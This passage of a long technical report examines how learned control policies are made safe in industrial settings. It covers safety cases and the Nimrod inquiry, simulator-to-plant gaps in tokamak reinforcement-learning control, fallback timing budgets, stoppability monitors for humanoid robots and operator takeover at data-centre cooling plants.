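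An operating company therefore has a strong incentive to argue for level D. It might point to a hypervisor, which ISO/IEC mention as a means of separation. A hypervisor isolates the software but can't stop the policy from upsetting the plant and triggering the safety system more often, so the company would also have to show that something else prevents this.

TR 5469 contains no binding requirements. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a commentary on the report, calls it an open question how engineers can verify machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. The successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will add requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards.

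The specification was still a draft in the second half of 2026. *ISO/IEC TS 22440 Inside the Standard*, from the consultancy Reynolds & Moore, announced a June webinar in which a voting committee member would discuss the future direction of part 1, which contains the requirements. The consultancy based a training course scheduled for mid-October on a draft. An operating company can use a draft as a checklist, but the final requirements may differ.

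### The Nimrod safety case

The main criticism of safety cases is that they can become paperwork that confirms what their authors already believe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft with a safety case, completed in 2005, that declared it safe. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod flying over Afghanistan caught fire when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

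*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), written by the judge who led the official inquiry, describes what went wrong with the Nimrod's safety case. The aircraft's original manufacturers took four years to write it. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few of them knew the document existed. It left 40 per cent of the risks without proper treatment, including the fatal one, which arose because fuel and hot pipes were close together in a bay with no fire suppression.

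*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's finding that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People could make the same assumption about a learned policy that has run for several years without trouble.

Haddon-Cave also warns that Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, can lead people to collect only supporting evidence, because the diagram starts with the goal of proving the system safe. AMLAS uses this notation, and its top claim is that the learned component meets its safety requirements, so the warning applies to it too. A developer who writes the safety case also has a commercial reason to conclude that the requirements are met.

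### Replies to the criticism

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. The inquiry recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short and writing them in-house with a major role for front-line staff. The people writing them should argue that the risks are under control and say which risks need more work. At the cooling plant, a control-room operator could have told the engineers straight away that the policy often runs a single chiller.

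Independent review is another safeguard if the reviewers examine the argument itself. Haddon-Cave cites an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The AMLAS-RL example shows that separating the teams isn't enough. The verifiers found the weakness near the obstacle but, like the developers, accepted an average as evidence that every mission would stay within the limit.

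Authors can also list the ways each sub-claim could be false, and for each one either give the evidence that rules it out or mark the doubt as open. Under the second sub-claim for the chillers, one entry would be "the chiller that trips may be the only one running". This makes looking for faults part of the author's job, and whoever approves the policy can see which doubts remain. The list can grow without end, so authors have to concentrate on the hazards that could do the most harm.

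Live indicators connect the argument to measurements from the plant. The cooling case assumes a chiller trips once per year of running time. If the DCS logs three trips in four months, engineers need to revise the case even if the water has never become too warm. They can also monitor how long a chiller takes to start and how often the policy runs in conditions it wasn't tested in. Indicators can't reveal an assumption that nobody has written down, such as one about cracks from repeated heating and cooling.

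These replies add work, and the 34 pieces of evidence in AMLAS are already hard to reconcile with Haddon-Cave's call for short documents. A company that retrains its policy every month may be tempted to change only the version number on its safety argument. Stating which evidence each update invalidates reduces the work of an honest revision.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

There is little direct evidence that safety cases work. Sujan (2016), in a review of six British industries, cites studies that found a lack of evidence for safety cases as a regulatory tool. *Safety Cases*, a paper by researchers at York, where AMLAS was developed, still raises questions about how and under what circumstances the method meets its users' needs, and how researchers could measure its effects.

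Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, writes that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson disputes this in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of Leveson's paper. The comparison can't settle whether safety cases make an industry safer. Offshore platforms handle flammable fluids at high pressure far from help, so they would probably have more serious accidents than most workplaces under any rules. Governments are also more likely to demand safety cases from dangerous industries.

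Comparing similar plants with and without safety cases would be fairer, but major accidents are too rare for a small study. If each plant has one every 1,000 years on average, 100 plants would together average one per decade. Even if safety cases halved that rate, a study of that size couldn't detect the difference.

An operating company can at least count the changes that resulted from writing the safety case, such as the rule to keep two chillers running. The count doesn't measure accidents prevented, but if a long safety case for a new policy led to no changes, the company should check whether the people who wrote the case were looking for problems.

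## How far a simulator can stand in for the plant

The safety case for the three chillers included 60 simulated years as evidence, which assumes that the simulator matches the plant. Most testing before release depends on the same assumption. Simulated tests are fast and harmless, but sceptics object that they show only how the policy behaves in the simulator. Testing on the plant avoids that objection but can take decades, and any failures are real. The dispute is therefore about the size of the difference between simulated and real behaviour, which researchers call the sim-to-real gap, and whether engineers can measure it before the policy takes control.

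### Building a simulator

Engineers can write a simulator from physical laws. For example, the temperature of a tank of cooling water changes at a rate equal to the heat flowing in minus the heat flowing out, divided by the water's heat capacity. Such a model often stays reasonable in conditions the plant has never operated in. But the engineers have to know every effect that matters, and some depend on details they can't find in a textbook, such as how fouled a particular plant's heat exchanger is.

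Engineers can instead fit a model, such as a neural network, to the plant's records. This can capture effects that nobody knows how to write down, but the records contain only what the old controller and the staff did. Suppose staff always start another chiller when the water gets warm. The records will then show more chillers running when the water is warmer, and a carelessly fitted model may predict that chillers heat the water. A policy trained on that model would switch chillers off in hot weather, when they are most needed.

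Many simulators combine physics with fitted models. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that DeepMind built for the chilled-water plants that cool large buildings. A commercial physics package calculates how water and heat move through the pipes. Short equations describe the chillers, pumps and cooling towers, and their coefficients come from measured data. The equation for a cooling tower can be written as

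T_out = T_in − (T_in − T_wet) · (1 − e^(−k))

where T_in and T_out are the temperatures of the water entering and leaving, and T_wet is the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach in the current weather. The positive number k depends on the pump and fan speeds, and engineers fit that dependence to the data. The physics fixes the form of the equation, so the water never leaves colder than T_wet, whatever the value of k. A model fitted only to data has no such floor, and a policy trained on it could come to rely on impossibly cold water.

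### Checking the simulator

In a step test, engineers change one input suddenly and compare the delay, speed and size of the response in the simulator and the plant. Chervonyi and colleagues made simpler checks of this kind. When they switched on more chillers or cooling towers in the model, the water got colder, and when they raised the outdoor temperature, the compressors used more power. These checks tested the direction of each effect but not its size. A harder check was whether the model would show two chillers using less power than one once the cooling load was high enough. It did, in agreement with data from a large commercial facility in the United States.

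Engineers can also compare the distributions of real and simulated readings. If a real temperature reading jumps by half a degree from minute to minute and the simulated reading jumps by a tenth of a degree, the policy will face far more noise in the plant than it did in training.

A stricter test uses production runs that engineers kept out of the fitting. They feed the recorded actions into the simulator and compare its predictions with what the plant did. Errors can build up, so a model that is accurate five minutes ahead may be badly wrong after a day. Even this test covers only the actions the old controller took. A learned policy is worth installing because it acts differently, so it tends to take the plant into conditions where engineers had the least data to fit the simulator.

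Chervonyi and colleagues call their checks "not exhaustive" and leave the transfer to a real facility for later work. Their simulator takes about ten seconds to compute each five-minute step. That is only 30 times real speed, so a single copy would need about 14 months to simulate the 300,000 hours that correspond to the IEC limit. Their training runs lasted ten steps, or 50 simulated minutes, and the policies controlled only the number of chillers or the chillers' temperature. A separate DeepMind project on commercial cooling went ahead without a simulator.

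### Why training exploits a simulator's errors

Training selects the policy with the best simulated score, so it favours policies whose performance the simulator overestimates. Suppose 100 policies would each save 10 per cent of a plant's energy, and the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best-looking policy will appear to save about 15 per cent but will save only 10 per cent when installed. Training may test far more than 100 versions of a policy, which can make the overestimate larger.

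Errors about timing can make the plant unstable. Let x be the gap between a temperature and its setpoint, and suppose the policy corrects it at a rate K:

dx/dt = −K · x(t − τ)

Here τ is the delay before an action takes effect. In a simulator without the delay, a larger K always closes the gap faster, so training increases K. In the plant, the loop is stable only if K · τ is less than π/2. With a delay of two minutes, K has to stay below about 0.79 per minute. A policy with K = 1 per minute would work in the simulator but make the plant's temperature swing more and more widely.

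### Magnetic control of a tokamak

Fusion research provides some of the most detailed comparisons between simulation and reality. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine in which magnetic coils hold a plasma, a very hot ionised gas, away from the walls. An elongated plasma drifts up or down faster and faster unless the coils push it back. If control fails, the plasma can collapse suddenly. This collapse, called a disruption, can damage the machine.

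*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes policies that DeepMind and the Swiss university EPFL trained in a simulator to control EPFL's TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The policies set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second, using magnetic sensor readings and coil currents. In each experiment, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed over to the policy. The team did not adjust the policies after training.

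The simulator was much simpler than a real plasma. It didn't calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma, and described the plasma's interior with a few parameters. The team compensated for this in the training:

- They added the delays and noise that they had measured in TCV's sensors and power supplies.
- They varied the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure and the concentration of current at its centre at random from run to run.
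- They used penalties, or ended the simulated run, to keep the policy away from conditions that the simulator represented poorly. For example, TCV's power supplies can get stuck when a coil's current changes direction, so the team penalised currents near zero. The policy learned to raise the voltage and cross zero quickly.

In the main test, the typical error in the plasma's boundary was 0.75 cm, against a target of 2 cm. The method for reconstructing the boundary is accurate only to about 1 cm. The policy also controlled a strongly elongated plasma whose vertical drift would have nearly tripled every 0.7 milliseconds if uncontrolled. Degrave and colleagues warn that their policies aren't guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and recommend an interlock or a simpler fallback controller for machines that can't tolerate them.

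*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) improved the method. The researchers gave the policy a running average of its error in the plasma current, which reduced a persistent offset in simulation. They cut the training time for one task from 40 hours to about 10 by splitting long training runs into shorter pieces. They also tried a stricter reward that kept increasing with accuracy when the error was already small. The table compares errors in simulation and on TCV. An X-point is a place where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself.

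| Task | Policy | Error in simulation | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the plasma's shape | Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Holding the plasma's shape | Updated training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Holding the plasma's shape | Updated training, stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |
| Positioning two X-points | Earlier policy | 3.46 cm | 3.66 cm |
| Positioning two X-points | Stricter reward | 0.27 cm | 1.74 cm |

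In the shape task, the stricter reward halved the simulated error but increased the real error by about a quarter. A developer who chose between the two updated policies by their simulated scores would have picked the one with the larger real error. Each real figure comes from a single shot, so chance may explain some of the difference. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training and that the policy trained with the stricter reward performed less well there.

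The stricter reward halved the real error in the X-point task, but that shot ended in a disruption 0.58 seconds after the handover. The 1.74 cm error covers only the time before control was lost, so that figure alone would not show the failure.

### What randomised training leaves out

Randomised training looks for the policy π that minimises

E_θ [ cost(π, θ) ]

where θ stands for the uncertain properties of the plant, drawn afresh for each simulated run. The policy doesn't receive θ as an input, so it has to work across the whole range.

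A policy can perform worse outside that range. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, tested policies on a larger tokamak. They based one policy's training on a plasma heated only by short 2-megawatt pulses, then ran the policy with continuous heating of 7.5 megawatts. It kept control but made larger errors, which disappeared when the heating was switched off. They propose that a future power plant define normal operation as the training range and activate its protection systems whenever the plasma leaves that range. A company running a chemical plant could use its policy's training range in the same way, for any property it can measure.

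Some combinations of properties inside the range are also rarely simulated. If engineers vary five properties independently, all five fall in their worst tenth about once in 100,000 runs. A policy could fail in all of those runs and its average performance would barely change. At TCV, the properties stayed constant throughout each simulated run, so the policies were not trained on properties that changed partway through. They still worked when heating was added during a real shot.

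The most serious mismatch between a simulator and the plant is in a property that nobody thought to vary during training. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, used reinforcement learning to plan how to shut a plasma down safely, and engineers programmed the plans into the TCV tokamak's ordinary control system. In one shot, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall was slightly larger than planned. This made the vertical instability grow about ten times as fast, and the shot ended in a disruption. The team then added errors in this gap to the training, and a later shot with similar errors did not show the sharp rise in instability. A research tokamak can tolerate a failure like this in order to learn from it, but a chemical plant may not be able to.

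### Gaps measured in 2025 and 2026

Subbotin and colleagues measured the errors of their newer policies over 11 shots on the San Diego machine. The plasma's centre was mostly within 0.7 cm of its target. The X-point was typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally and 4 cm vertically. Because the errors clustered around particular values, the researchers think differences between the simulator and the machine were the main limit on precision.

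Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, tested their simulator by replaying two recorded shots with the same conventional controller that had run them. To match the recordings, they had to add noise and multiply the simulated position signal by 2.6 for one shot and 2.3 for the other. Without these corrections, the simulated controller tended to lose a plasma that the real controller had held. Because they used a different factor for each shot, the match is stronger evidence that the simulator can be adjusted to fit a known result than that it can predict a new one.

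Xing and colleagues trained their policy on a model of one shot, and it worked unchanged in more than ten others, for a limited period in each. In seven representative shots, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about the same as the conventional controller's, and it used less coil voltage. A feedback controller can tolerate some errors in the model it was trained on because it keeps correcting what it measures. A forecast of how often the plant will fail isn't corrected this way, so a simulator may be good enough for training a policy but not for certifying it.

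Measurements can also differ between training and use. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) points out that measurements reconstructed after a shot are cleaner than those available during it. Its method converts the cleaner data into what the policy would have received in real time and trains on the result. A chemical plant has the same problem if engineers train a policy on laboratory analyses that arrive hours after the sample was taken.

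A simulator can model the process accurately but leave out the equipment around it. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026), Wang, Mele and colleagues used a neural network to set target currents for a conventional controller on the TCV tokamak. In simulation, the system completed an early shutdown smoothly. On the machine, the shutdown also began well, but the protection system misclassified the rapid fall in plasma current as a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption. A chemical plant's interlocks could similarly react to a harmless but unfamiliar move by a learned policy.

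It can be hard to tell what a simulated failure means without results from the machine. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, tested a policy on 1,024 simulated start-ups of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The policy held the final plasma shape to the end in 73 per cent of runs with low target currents, but in only 28 per cent of runs with high ones. Adishchev and colleagues believe many of the high-current targets are unattainable, and they assume the simulator has been verified. The failures could equally come from the policy or the simulator.

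### From software to closed-loop operation

Developers can narrow these uncertainties by replacing the simulated parts with real ones in stages.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Poor control in modelled conditions, including dangerous ones | Errors in the model and effects it omits |
| Hardware-in-the-loop: the real control computer runs a simulated plant | Late outputs, swapped signals, wrong units and, if connected, unexpected interlock trips | Errors in the simulated process |
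| Silent running beside the working controller (shadow mode) | Noisy or missing readings, unfamiliar conditions and strange proposals | How the plant would respond to the policy's actions |
| Advisory operation | The plant's response to actions that people accept | The effects of rejected actions, and behaviour in loops too fast for people |
| Closed-loop operation | How the policy and plant affect each other over time | Rare events and slow wear, until they happen |

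Hardware tests find faults unrelated to the quality of the policy. At TCV, the control computer had 50 microseconds to calculate each action, so Degrave and colleagues ran an automatic timing test on every policy before using it. A test with the real protection system connected would probably have exposed the false alarm that ended the early shutdown. Wang, Pau and colleagues used two of their nine shots to resolve a fault in TCV's older control software that a simulation of the plasma alone could not have shown.

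Silent running is easy to overrate because the policy's proposals don't affect the plant. Suppose the policy proposes opening a valve and the existing controller keeps the valve shut. A minute later, the policy is responding to conditions that its own action would have changed. Its proposals can look sensible for months without showing whether it could run the plant by itself.

Advisory operation worked at Yokkaichi because the column needed adjusting only about every 15 minutes. A tokamak policy can take 10,000 actions a second, too many for a person to approve, so tokamak teams instead give policies control for short periods. Subbotin and colleagues built their system to allow policy tests at the end of shots, after other researchers had finished their experiments. They first gave a policy control for half a second, then for three seconds. In the longer test, the plasma's outer edge moved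 much closer to the wall than intended, partly because the heating was stronger than in the shot used for training.

### Predictions that could settle the question

The most convincing evidence would come from predictions that engineers record before the plant runs. Wang, Pau and colleagues did this when they raised the plasma current by 20 per cent, to a level for which they had no shutdown data from comparable plasmas. Their simulator combined physics with neural networks, and they had fitted it to 311 earlier shots and checked it on 131 others. In one of the two new shots, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted ranges. In the other, they strayed further because a heating beam failed and the plasma had an instability that the simulator didn't include. Both shutdowns succeeded, but two shots are too few to show how reliable the predictions are.

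An operating company could run a larger test of this kind. It would freeze the policy and the simulator, then record the simulator's 90 per cent prediction range for each week's energy use over the next 20 weeks. If the ranges are right, energy use should fall inside them in about 18 weeks. If it does so in only ten, the simulator is overconfident, and engineers shouldn't trust the failure rates they calculate from it. The test should include hot weather or a change of raw material, because steady weeks are easy to predict.

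To check whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, the company could also run several acceptable ones on the plant and compare their order there with the simulator's. This would show whether the reversal at TCV was a fluke or a common problem.

Alarm counts can test the simulator as well as the policy. Suppose the simulator predicts two high-temperature alarms a year and the plant logs eight in the first year. If the prediction were right and the alarms independent, a year with eight or more would occur only about once in a thousand years. Engineers would then have good reason to reject the simulated accident rate too.

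## Whether a safe fallback exists and can be reached in time

Even a simulator that predicts failures correctly doesn't prevent them. When the policy fails on the real plant, a guard or a person has to bring the plant to a safe state. This works only if such a state exists and the plant can get there before anything breaks. Engineers can check the timing with a simple budget:

t_detect + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

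To reach a safe fallback in time, the total time needed to notice the fault, choose a response and carry it out, including the time the plant takes to respond, must be shorter than the time from the fault to the first damage. These times must be worked out separately for each fault.

### A cooling plant has minutes

In the earlier safety case, if the only running chiller trips, the water warms from 8°C to its 15°C limit in seven minutes, but a standby chiller takes ten to start. Even if the DCS detects the trip instantly, the water reaches its limit three minutes before the standby chiller starts, so faster software can't prevent this.

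Doubling the water in the circuit would allow enough time to reach the fallback. The same heat would warm the water half as fast, giving the plant 14 minutes and leaving four for detecting the trip and deciding how to respond. The DCS would have to use the chiller's own trip signal, because a temperature alarm set at 10°C would take all four minutes to go off.

The original plant can reach a safe fallback in time when the fault is in the policy. If the policy's computer freezes, the chillers keep their last settings, and the DCS can detect the missing signal and switch to conventional control within seconds. The load and the weather will hardly have changed by then, and the plant keeps producing.

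### A plasma may have a millisecond

The vertical drift of an elongated plasma grows exponentially, z(t) = z₀ · e^(t/τ), where z₀ is the initial displacement. In the strongly elongated plasma on the TCV tokamak, τ was about 0.7 milliseconds. Suppose the plasma starts 1 mm off centre and the coils can't bring it back from beyond 1 cm. Then

t_harm = 0.7 × ln 10 ≈ 1.6 milliseconds

In a window of about 1.6 milliseconds, a policy that acts 10,000 times a second can take about 16 actions. A guard has to intervene within the same window, so it can't spend several milliseconds simulating a backup controller first.

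Other instabilities develop more slowly, and some give advance warning. In September 2026 the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory announced PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning), a framework for running several learned models together on DIII-D, the tokamak in San Diego. According to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), the underlying paper appeared in the journal *Nuclear Fusion*. In that paper, *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues describe four stages that run in a fixed order:

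1. The input stage collects measurements and checks them for errors, such as a temperature below zero or a reading that is too old.
2. The models estimate what the plasma is doing or is about to do.
3. The controllers turn those estimates into commands for the heating beams, microwaves, gas valves and coils.
4. The output stage looks for conflicting commands and holds each command between a fixed minimum and maximum.

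A controller issues no command if an input it needs has an error. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same device, the output stage sends neither and alerts the staff. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, a trade-news report (gHale, 2026), describes the output stage as one that "resolves" such conflicts, which overstates what it does.

Before the plasma starts, people set the target pressure or density, the limits on the commands and, in some experiments, how strongly the controller reacts. Nuclear Engineering International's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions* reports that in earlier work at DIII-D, researchers also smoothed out changes the model would have made too quickly. During a shot, PACMAN completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds, while a person needs seconds to react.

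The team tested PACMAN in five experiments.

| Task | What the system could adjust | Time to run the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and internal heat barriers | Beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms | A reinforcement learning policy chose all the heating commands, within fixed limits |
| Tearing modes, which break up the magnetic surfaces that hold heat in | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms | The model predicted the instability about 200 ms ahead, and the system prevented it |
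| Bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | Nothing directly | 0.2 ms | The model predicted bursts, typically about 100 ms ahead, for a separate controller |
| Waves driven by fast particles | Beams | 0.65 ms | The system detected the waves and controlled them |
| Density and rotation | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms | The system brought both to the researchers' targets |

Rothstein and colleagues describe all five as successful but leave the detailed results to separate papers, and they give no failure rates.

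The controller in the tearing-mode experiment can respond in time because it gets an early warning. Of the 200 milliseconds available, a cycle takes about 20 and the mirrors need about 100 to have an effect, which leaves about 80. Running the model takes less than one millisecond, so a faster chip would save almost no time. A conventional controller starts later because it can detect a tearing mode only once the mode exists. Princeton Engineering (2024) reported that an earlier controller on the same machine gave up to 300 milliseconds of warning.

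False alarms also do little harm in this experiment, because the plasma keeps running during the response. When the estimated probability of a tearing mode passes 10 per cent, one microwave source changes its aim. A second follows at 20 per cent, and so on.

PACMAN's weakness is that it sends nothing when it meets a bad reading or a conflict. Rothstein and colleagues concede that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, since a plasma already drifting towards an instability can become unstable before the next good measurement. They suggest a planned shutdown sequence as a future default. They also rule PACMAN out for the fast vertical instability, which has to stay with a quicker controller. So although PACMAN limits what its learned components can do, it relies on other systems to bring the plasma to a safe state.

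### Why cutting power doesn't make a humanoid safe

An emergency stop on a robot arm bolted to the floor can simply cut the power. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto someone.

A rough calculation shows how little time there is. Treat the robot as a stiff pole with its weight 1 metre above the floor. Without corrections, a small lean θ₀ grows as

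θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t / 0.32 s)

If the robot can't recover from a lean of more than 10 degrees, it has just under a second before it reaches that limit when it starts at 1 degree, but only 0.42 seconds when it starts at 5. It may fall sooner if its knees go slack.

Computing takes up little of that time. China's first national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027. According to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they require a robot to update its readings of its own body at least 200 times a second, or every 5 milliseconds, and to recalculate its whole-body motion within 20 milliseconds. They also recommend joint control within 1 millisecond. Together these delays come to at most 26 milliseconds. Most of the time is spent moving the body, and whether the movement succeeds depends on the robot's position when the stop begins.

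### Safe-stoppability monitors

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate whether a stop would succeed. In their design, the stop button starts a fallback policy that brings the robot to a standing pose with both feet on the ground. They define the stoppability of a state x as

V(x) = P[ the robot reaches the pose within the time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way ]

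A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. The set of stoppable states is a probabilistic analogue of the recoverable set in a Simplex guard. The fallback ends with the robot standing, which is a weaker safe state than most plants have because the robot still needs power to stay upright.

Testing thousands of stops on a real robot would wreck it, so the researchers simulated them. They recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it away and putting it down. They loaded moments from such runs into a simulator, triggered the fallback and labelled each moment by the outcome. After each round of training, they sampled more densely where the network had made large errors. With about 7,300 moments labelled this way, the network found 87.9 per cent of unsafe moments, against 78.3 per cent with the same amount of evenly spaced data.

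In the other unsafe moments, the monitor labels a stop "safe" when it would fail. The table shows how the share of these false "safe" labels varies across several tests of separately trained monitors.

| Test | Safe moments recognised | Unsafe moments wrongly called safe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, standard training | 94.3% | 12.1% |
| Simulation, floor with more grip | 91.5% | 25.3% |
| Simulation, most cautious threshold | 62.1% | 0.6% |
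| Movements recorded on the real robot | 70.0% | 5.9% |

Extra grip makes the robot trip when it stops suddenly, because its feet can't slip a little. Changing the factory's floor coating could therefore invalidate the monitor even if the robot stays the same.

Sun and colleagues argue that the most cautious setting satisfies the risk reduction that SIL 2 requires, because it catches over 99 per cent of unsafe moments in simulation (99.73 per cent in their text, 99.38 in their table). But that figure measures only the monitor, and a SIL rating covers the whole safety function, including the sensors, the computer and the fallback itself. In a test on five runs of the real robot's movements, the monitor missed about one unsafe moment in 17, and the outcomes there apparently also came from simulated stops. The cautious setting also flags 38 per cent of safe moments as unsafe, so a robot that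 stopped at every warning would get little work done.

The monitor's warning may also come too late. Sun and colleagues want the monitor to trigger a stop when V(x) falls below the threshold. If V(x) falls gradually from 99 to 95 per cent, a stop will probably still work. But in their task, most failures happened when the robot was standing still and its upper body hit something during the stop, and the outcome from a given position hardly varied. So V(x) can drop from nearly 100 per cent to nearly 0 as an arm reaches into a gap, and a stop triggered after the drop will fail. The monitor would have to warn before the arm goes in, or the robot would have to withdraw the arm before stopping.

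Sun and colleagues suggest such a recovery move as future work, along with connecting the monitor to the robot's switching logic. They have measured how well the monitor predicts failed stops, but have not yet shown that it prevents any.

### Humanoids on the production line

Factories are already trying out humanoids. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, the Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers on working car production lines in Hungary and Germany. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, gives a success rate of 96 per cent and notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the trial's length, the number of attempts or the line's pace.

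That rate measures sorting and doesn't directly measure safety. A dropped bracket counts as a failure even if nobody is near it, and a robot can sort perfectly from positions in which it couldn't stop safely. Picking and placing were the riskiest phases for the G1, and they make up most of the Mercedes task. Google DeepMind published a safety benchmark on the same day, but it tests whether models refuse harmful instructions disguised as normal ones. The 99.5 per cent score that 凤凰网 reports is for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon.

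No finished international safety standard covers industrial mobile robots that balance. The proposal for one, available from BSI, the British standards body, explains that the existing standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, while the one for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill this gap. Its scope includes robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", but it was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in mid-2028. A second part, on installing such robots in a workplace, will follow.

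Another international standard for legged robots appeared in September 2026. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) describes it as a test of performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles, so a robot could pass it without showing that it can stop safely.

### When stopping is the hazard

Some fixed plants, like humanoid robots, can't be made safe just by switching them off. In a reactor whose contents give off heat, the material inside keeps reacting after the feed valve closes, so the cooling pump and stirrer have to keep running. An emergency stop that cut all power could cause the runaway reaction it was meant to prevent. In a glass furnace, a long stop lets the melt solidify and can ruin the furnace. On the TCV tokamak, a false alarm in the protection system caused a plasma disruption.

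In such plants, engineers have to compare the risk of stopping with the risk of carrying on. Let p be the probability that carrying on after an alarm leads to an accident with damage D. Let q be the probability that the stop itself leads to one with damage S, and let C be the cost of lost production. Stopping is the better choice if

p · D > q · S + C

Suppose an accident would cost €10 million whether it came from running on or from a stop that went wrong, one stop in 100 goes wrong, and each stop loses €100,000 of production. The expected cost of stopping is then €200,000, so a stop pays only if the chance of an accident from running on after an alarm is at least 2 per cent. If a guard raises many false alarms, that chance can be lower, and stopping then leaves the plant worse off. Where people could be hurt, the company first has to keep the risk to them within its limit, whatever the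 lost production costs.

Gentler fallbacks include shutting the reactor's feed while cooling continues and taking a plasma through a planned shutdown. These responses need working pumps, coils and controls, so engineers have to check that the original fault can't disable that equipment too. For example, a power cut would stop both the main pump and a backup pump on the same electrical supply.

### Which plants suit a guard

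A guard works best where a simple controller can hold the plant steady for as long as necessary, and where the plant changes slowly compared with the time it takes to switch to it. Both conditions hold for most policy faults in a cooling plant. At Yokkaichi, where conventional control had failed, manual control could serve as the fallback.

Fast plasmas and walking robots are poor candidates today for relying on a safe fallback. In a plasma, a backup can exist but has very little time to take over. A humanoid robot's computers are fast enough, but from some positions its fallback fails no matter how early they trigger it.

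Plant designers can do more about this than policy developers. They can add water to a cooling circuit, keep a second chiller running, or slow a robot near people, where the Chinese standards advise at most 0.5 metres per second. Earlier prediction helps where a mild correction is enough, as with the tearing modes. For humanoids, the most useful change may be a safer position to stop in. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new Agility Robotics model that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, and if it can stay kneeling without its motors, cutting the power becomes safe again.

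## Whether control-room operators can take over from the controller

When no automatic fallback fits the fault, an operator has to take over. After months of watching the learned policy run well, the operator must notice that it has gone wrong, work out why, and run the plant by hand before anything breaks.

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise plant owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when there is no human in the loop. The agencies argue that people understand the context of a decision and that regular involvement keeps them in practice for emergencies. Staff can also check the AI's output against their own senses or a separate instrument. Process-safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) add in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* that a person can recognise a false alarm and so prevent a needless shutdown.

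Staff at Google's data centres who had to approve an AI's recommendations found that this took too much effort, and asked whether the AI could control the cooling directly.

### Google's data-centre cooling

At first, the system only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from past sensor readings to predict a building's energy efficiency. Two further sets of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would stay within operating limits. The team switched the recommendations on and off at a working data centre, and cooling used 40 per cent less energy with them on.

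Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that the AI was controlling the cooling at several data centres. Staff had previously carried out its recommendations themselves. They had learned from them, for example to spread the load over more machines, but carrying them out took too much work and supervision. Dan Fuenffinger, who worked with the system, told DataCentreNews UK that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes.

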